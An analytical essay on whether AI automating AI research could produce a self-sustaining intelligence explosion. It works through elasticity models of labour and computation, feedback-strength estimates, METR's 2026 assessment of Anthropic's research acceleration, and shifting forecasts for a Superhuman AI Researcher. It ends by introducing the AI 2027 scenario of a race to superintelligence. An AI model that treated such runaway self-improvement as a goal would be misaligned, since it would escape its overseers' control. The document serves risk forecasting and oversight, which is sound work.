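F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is the computation available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of computation. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

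Suppose that labour and computation have equal weights and both start at 1, so F is also 1. The company then adds researchers but no chips. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). As L grows, 0.5/L approaches zero, so even unlimited labour only doubles the amount of research. At σ = 0.8, labour's term also approaches zero, but F approaches 0.5^(−4), or 16 times the original amount of research.

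| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

The speedup in research has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9, it is 512 times the original speed. Even a ceiling of 16 would let a company do sixteen years of its original staff's research in one year. So a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion from sustaining itself and still allow a dramatic burst of progress.

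The table also shows why σ is hard to measure. A company that doubled its research staff without buying chips would get 33% more research if σ were 0.5 and 46% more if it were 2. Those two values imply very different futures, but ordinary year-to-year variation could hide the difference between them.

To find out when the feedback would sustain itself, Whitfill and Wu put F into Jones's equation for the growth of ideas. With the symbols used earlier, where λ measures how much of the extra research effort counts and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, it becomes:

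dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × F^λ

A is software efficiency and θ is a constant. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, while the chips for experiments stay fixed. Growth is then explosive under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ) × λ has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative.

When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as r > 1 in Forethought's model. Greenblatt's estimate applies to the case where σ is exactly 1, because he multiplied r by a fixed labour weight of 0.6. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling and extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion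 without any AI.

By Ord's argument about cycle times, if each experiment takes a minimum amount of time, capability wouldn't become infinite on a particular date even with σ above 1.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If wages rise relative to the price of computation, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more computation per employee. If it can't, the ratio will hardly change. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula implies:

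ln(computation ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computation) + a constant

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from company accounts or, where there were none, from job advertisements and salary websites. The cost of renting graphics processors served as the price of computation.

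This gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. When wages doubled relative to the price of computation, companies used about six times as much computation per employee. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the feedback.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, because larger models may need larger experiments. Their estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

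The two estimates differ because computation got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth, but the best models take a hundred times as much computation to train. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on chips. If we count computation as the input, the company has shifted its spending towards something that got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour with chips. If we count experiments as the input, it has spent more of its budget on something that got more expensive, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

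Neither estimate is strong evidence. While chips were getting cheaper during these years, the companies enlarged their models enormously, partly because they had learned that larger models worked better. The estimate of 2.58 may therefore count purchases that the companies would have made anyway as a response to falling prices. It also falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of computation is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe this last result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold. With equal weights, however, a value of 0.89 would still allow a more than 300-fold increase in research.

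The estimate based on experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu measured the number of full-size experiments as research computation divided by training computation. They had no yearly figures for research computation and assumed it was always a third of training computation, so the number of experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

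Automated researchers also may not need so many full-size experiments. If they were better than people at using small tests to predict the results of large ones, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues' work gives a reason for caution, because small tests would have underestimated the transformer's advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving different teams random amounts of labour and computation. This would be expensive with human researchers, but using AI researchers would be cheaper and allow much larger changes. With a hundred times the labour, the possible results in the table range from 2 to 30, so they should be easy to tell apart. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both would also be cheaper, but their guesses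 would have to be very precise to distinguish 33% from 46%.

### How strong the feedback is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill, Wu and seven co-authors try to measure the feedback without first working out how labour and computation combine. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the nine said they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

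Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here r is again the returns to software research. The other two terms are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. ε(R,C) measures how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and ε(C,A) measures how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises. If the product is above 1, an improvement in software produces enough extra research to make the next improvement come faster.

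Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their inputs are rough:

1. Software efficiency and research inputs both grow about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score, so ε(C,A) is 6.5.
3. The product therefore reaches 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is 0.15.

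At this threshold, where r is 1, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and those points double research effort. The next doubling of efficiency then takes exactly as long as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made programmers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback isn't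 yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Reasonable changes to the inputs make a large difference:

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback (it needs to be above 1) |
|---|---|
| AI makes researchers four times as productive | 0.56 |
| The same, but labour has a weight of 0.6 in research | 0.34 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive | 0.28 |
| AI makes researchers 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 |
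| AI makes them four times as productive, and software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |

Greenblatt's weight of 0.6 is one way to allow for the shortage of chips. With that weight, if researchers become four times as productive but have no more computation for experiments, research effort rises only 2.3-fold. The figures of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range reported in a METR survey of technical workers, not all of whom work on AI.

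Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold growth in software efficiency, which would reverse the conclusion. But research inputs have probably been growing faster too, which would lower r again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this, so nobody can say how far it should lower r.

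OpenAI's increase also suggests that the feedback is getting stronger, because a company wouldn't shift so many chips to AI coding unless it found the results valuable. In Anthropic's April 2026 comparisons, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

An average of 9% per point could hide much of this change. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 40% and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have raised it by about 14%, which is almost at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

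If the feedback began, it might not last, because AI could improve some parts of the work much faster than others. Once those parts required almost no resources, the remaining parts would limit the speed of progress, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

A shortage of chips for training could matter even if experiments were unlimited. In the usual formula, capability depends on software efficiency multiplied by training computation, or A × T. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme alternative:

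C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, better software helps until A reaches 100 and C reaches 10,000, but after that it doesn't help until the company has more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that many software gains depend on scale, which suggests that the truth is somewhere between the two formulas. The main calculation uses the usual formula, so the real threshold may be higher than 15% if the stock of chips is fixed.

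In practice, AI companies do buy more chips, and more capable AI brings in revenue that helps pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues think this additional feedback loop is already happening and could speed up progress even without a large effect on the wider economy. But the loop can run only as fast as companies can make chips and build data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

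### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Measuring AI labour as a single quantity can make it easy to miss another bottleneck. The usual model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress.

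Tadepalli defines efficiency as how much research a given amount of computation produces on tasks that AI can already do. It improves if, for example, better software halves the computation needed to run an AI that writes code. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, which grows if AI learns to choose a research question, a task that previously only people could do.

His model links both to the level of AI technology, A:

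output per unit of computation = c × A^η

share of tasks that only people can do = A^(−μ)

The exponents η and μ measure how fast efficiency and capability improve as the technology advances. An explosion requires both of these conditions:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

In words, efficiency has to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and AI has to take over human tasks fast enough that people don't hold up the research. In this model, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1.

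Neither kind of progress is enough alone. If AI only gets cheaper, the company can run more and more copies, but they end up waiting for the people who do the remaining tasks. If AI only takes over more tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more work.

Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks left for people limit how much research can be done. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, if AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times what the human staff could do alone. The limit rises to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and 130,000 times if it can do 99%.

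An explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model with σ below 1 because the scarce input is human labour, which becomes less important as AI takes over people's tasks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the scarce input is computation, and its weight never changes. For a shortage of experiments to fade as the shortage of labour does, AI would have to keep reducing the share of research that needs large experiments.

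Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that has to be above 1. For efficiency, he divides the natural logarithm of its yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by that of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks resemble those of AI research tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Counting only the growth that comes from better software, he gets a ratio of 3.45.

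Both central estimates are therefore above 1, but the 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at once, both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out computation for experiments, so some of the simulated explosions might stop for lack of chips.

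The capability estimate depends on how well METR's tasks represent research. Those tasks have clear instructions and are scored, while a researcher often has to decide what the problem is. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days for the time horizon. With his other inputs unchanged, his condition would fail if the time horizon for real research tasks took more than about 15 months to double.

### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

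Data from inside OpenAI suggest that real research is much harder for AI than METR's tasks. The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam uses these data in a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away.

According to OpenAI figures that Naam cites, the company's models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, without human help. Their time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and similar in July alone. METR had estimated an 80% time horizon of three hours for Mythos Preview. Naam extrapolated from ECI scores and expected about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times OpenAI's internal figure.

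Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. Researchers may also give harder work to better models, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models improve. But if the time horizon for real research isn't growing, Tadepalli's capability condition isn't met, even though METR's horizons are rising quickly.

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With their other inputs, that would mean AI had raised research effort by only 28% to 64% since early 2025. If Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold gain and it applies to research as a whole, the shortfall is less than 2 times. The answers in METR's survey of technical workers imply a shortfall of about 3.5 to 7 times.

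The size of the gap depends mostly on how much AI helps with research today, and companies have measured this largely by asking their own staff. The estimate of r matters nearly as much, since doubling r would halve the gap. Even an accurate figure for the gap wouldn't give a date for closing it, because the date also depends on how fast the feedback is getting stronger. A feedback loop that is ten times too weak would become self-sustaining in a little over three years if its strength doubled every year, but never if its strength stayed the same.

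Naam was pessimistic about returns before these data existed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his argument that designing a mind may get harder with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because doubling the designer's ability raises the achievable level by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. The essay objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, when a capable AI could obtain more computers or take more time. That reply is good if the AI's owners can buy chips, but weaker for an explosion on fixed hardware, where the only extra computing power comes from using the same chips more efficiently.

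Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* supports Naam's conclusion with a different argument, that the more agents and computation a company applies to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. This would mean a low λ. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These findings make an explosion less likely but, like Thorstad's similar objection, don't rule it out.

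On the other side, Noahpinion cites METR's later report on Anthropic, which attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Noahpinion also quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that in both fields a tireless system can find many results that people have missed.

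Patel's comparison is plausible for the parts of AI research whose results a program can check with little computation, such as making existing code run faster. It is less convincing for new training methods, because testing whether a method works on a large model may require training one, while a computer can check a formal proof without training anything.

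## What METR found inside Anthropic in 2026

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rely on what companies choose to publish. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Most but not all of the staff on the project accepted the doubling.

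Even a doubling was surprising. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing computation, so METR thought a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow very fast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The finding doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. It also doesn't show how much of the change came from AI.

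### What METR could see and what it could publish

The team was small, equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 members of staff and studied internal data, including:

- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released
- the history of its software efficiency
- the computation it used for training
- its headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
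- the amount of code its staff produced and its spending on AI agents

Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers the possible conflicts of interest. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety.

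METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a cut mattered, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

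Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that he agreed with many of the findings. He confirmed that AI is speeding up the company's research, though he thought the effect was hard to quantify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply, in which he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

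His argument is convincing for descriptions of training methods, but less so for summary figures such as the yearly growth in software efficiency, because a competitor can't copy a growth rate. Those figures would also be the most useful for estimating r, the returns to software research.

### How much faster the scores rose

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

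That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains. The result also depends on how the index treats the difficulty of its test tasks. When models pass nearly every task, the distance between two high scores depends heavily on how hard the few remaining tasks are. Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing that point. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about difficulty, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

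| Analysis of the scores | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower result with all developers' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, so comparing everyone on the same tests could understate Anthropic's progress. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 would be a moderate acceleration, while 1.9 is nearly a doubling.

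METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

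These models help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. They make it harder to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual, which someone could argue from the public models alone. Part of the rise could still be a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data quite well. The slope matters more for a forecast because a company can't count on another jump.

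*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of running comments, raises a more serious problem. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but began rising faster by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic might have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

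If so, the faster trend could last for years without any feedback from AI, since OpenAI's scores stayed on their steeper line after 2024. The shape of the curve can't show what caused the faster trend, because either a new training method or steady help from AI could produce the same line. METR had other evidence about where the gains came from, but much of it is in the part that Anthropic removed.

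### Why faster growth in training computation isn't the cause

Before METR's assessment, outsiders could only guess how much computation Anthropic used. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, speculates that training the model took about 10^27 operations. That roughly matches the industry's long-term trend, but it could still have been above the trend for Anthropic's own models. In that case, progress might slow again once the company's computation returned to its usual trend.

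METR could check this against Anthropic's figures for training computation, which covered pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade). Training computation grows every year, and that growth already contributed to the old rate of progress, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that training computation did not cause the acceleration.

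The steeper line in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so the earlier rate was about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale, computation would have to grow an extra eight- or ninefold a year to add another 14 points. By this rough calculation, training computation would have to grow more than 40-fold a year instead of the industry's usual fivefold, a change that would be hard to miss in Anthropic's records.

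This rules out one explanation for the acceleration, but training runs aren't the only use of computation in AI research. A company can run more experiments or pay for more AI agents without its final training runs growing any faster.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

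The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's research. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, a factor called the AI-attributable acceleration. With the same share, the factor is 1.24 at the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, and 2.6 at the high end, where it is three times as fast.

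In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that 80% is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can test more ideas, so the company has a strong reason to buy more computation for experiments. Part of the acceleration then comes from the extra computation. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

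If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research computation, software progress becomes twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He adds that this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Which share is more useful depends on the question. Anthropic may have bought the extra chips only because AI made them more valuable, so without AI it might have lost both parts of the gain. That is a good reason to count both when predicting what a company with plenty of money will do next. For an explosion on fixed hardware, only the part from labour counts, because the company couldn't buy more chips. Tadepalli also concludes that his result favours rules that limit computation for research.

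The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also looked at the growth in spending and other inputs. Naam reports that they found this growth seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much came from AI.

### Why staff can feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

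METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, which takes little thought, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI is far better now, but people may still misjudge its effect. In May 2026 METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and how the company framed the questions.

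The polls also leave unclear what "12 times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests testing an earlier claim of a fourfold gain by asking whether Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. A twelvefold gain would mean twelve hours of work in every hour, and the
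 post considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely by that standard.

People who say they are several times as productive may only mean that they work faster. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more of them. Someone who runs twelve experiments in the time one used to take may feel twelve times as productive. But the researcher would have chosen the most promising experiment first, so the other eleven are probably worth less. METR's survey of technical workers fits this pattern. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by only 1.4 to 2 times.

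Code counts, like opinions, are an unreliable measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this overstates the gain in productivity. From this increase, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

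Even a real twelvefold gain in labour could lead to only about a doubling of overall progress, for two reasons. Researchers still have to share the computation for experiments. Software also supplies only part of progress, perhaps half, and the part that comes from training computation hasn't sped up. For example:

| Assumption about computation | Speed of software progress with 12 times the labour | Speed of overall progress |
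|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula, with a weight of 0.55 for labour | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Labour can't easily replace computation (σ = 0.5, equal weights) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

The last column assumes that software used to supply half of all progress, so the first row is the average of 3.9 and 1. Both results fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the much larger number that staff report doesn't refute METR's estimate. This doesn't make the polls reliable, since a true gain of four or five times would also fit.

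### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic had published lower estimates than METR's. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of a doubling. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

The private version of the August report was less certain. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private report also said it was plausible Anthropic had passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

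In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

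The two sides' figures differ only slightly. METR's central figures put the acceleration attributable to AI at 1.8, below 2, so Anthropic's September statement could be correct even if its overall pace has doubled. The total acceleration and AI's share of it are both too uncertain for either side to show that the factor is above or below 2. The distinction matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to thresholds. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads the assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

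Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its internal research by mid-2027.

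The 26% would account for only a small part of a doubling. Suppose it refers to working time, and that people no longer spend any time on that share of the research. If the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

That fits what the staff told METR. They said research is faster mainly because AI assists people, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that it might soon.

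### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection is that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He made this argument in September with data from OpenAI and extended it in November in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, after Google and OpenAI published more figures.

At an 80% success rate, AI completed research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the AI's tools. Extrapolating METR's time horizons from benchmark scores gives about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

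Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google use expert times and the full factor of ten applies, gaps of about threefold and fourfold remain. Naam argues that this difference in measurement is too small to explain the whole gap.

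Naam's evidence about growth matters more for a forecast, because a constant gap, even a large one, would delay a given capability by only a few doublings. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would predict. If that continues, benchmark scores could keep rising quickly while AI takes over real research slowly.

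These data don't contradict METR's main finding, which concerns the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at a different company. An AI that can be trusted to work alone for only 16 minutes can still save hours every day for a researcher who divides the work into short tasks and checks the results. The time horizon may also grow slowly because staff give better models harder work, as Naam himself recognised in September.

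They do cast doubt on how much a doubling of the index score means. METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration, partly because the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. It adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Naam similarly argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration on the public scores came from catching up with the leading models.

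The estimate might also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased again, and index scores have sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Monthly success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks would help show whether the gains on benchmarks carry over.

### Whether the pace could keep rising

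METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, data, and computation for training and experiments. Because it also saw no sign of strongly diminishing returns, it thinks there is a significant risk that further progress will lead to faster acceleration.

METR isn't confident in this assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the details from the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found evidence that the bottlenecks are weak or just didn't find evidence that they are strong.

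The finding about computation for experiments also has limited bearing on an explosion on fixed hardware. Anthropic keeps buying chips, so a shortage that would stop progress on a fixed stock might not appear in its records. Whitfill and Wu's question about how far labour can replace computation remains open. METR's finding is more relevant to a forecast for the next year, when Anthropic will probably have more chips.

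Human attention could also limit progress, even without a shortage of chips, data or ideas. While AI mainly assists people, extra copies end up waiting for them, as in Tadepalli's model of research tasks. The next acceleration may therefore depend on whether AI moves beyond early signs of autonomous research to contributions that people no longer need to supervise closely.

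## How the AI Futures Project's dates moved to 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used them to bring its forecast forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads this small research group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

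The AI Futures Project moved its dates later before moving them earlier, and it has also changed the milestones it forecasts. A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
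| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
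| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 |

The superhuman coder is an older and somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so forecasts for the two don't form a single series. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder both moved about two years earlier.

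### The 2027 scenario

The group became well known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the leading company slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

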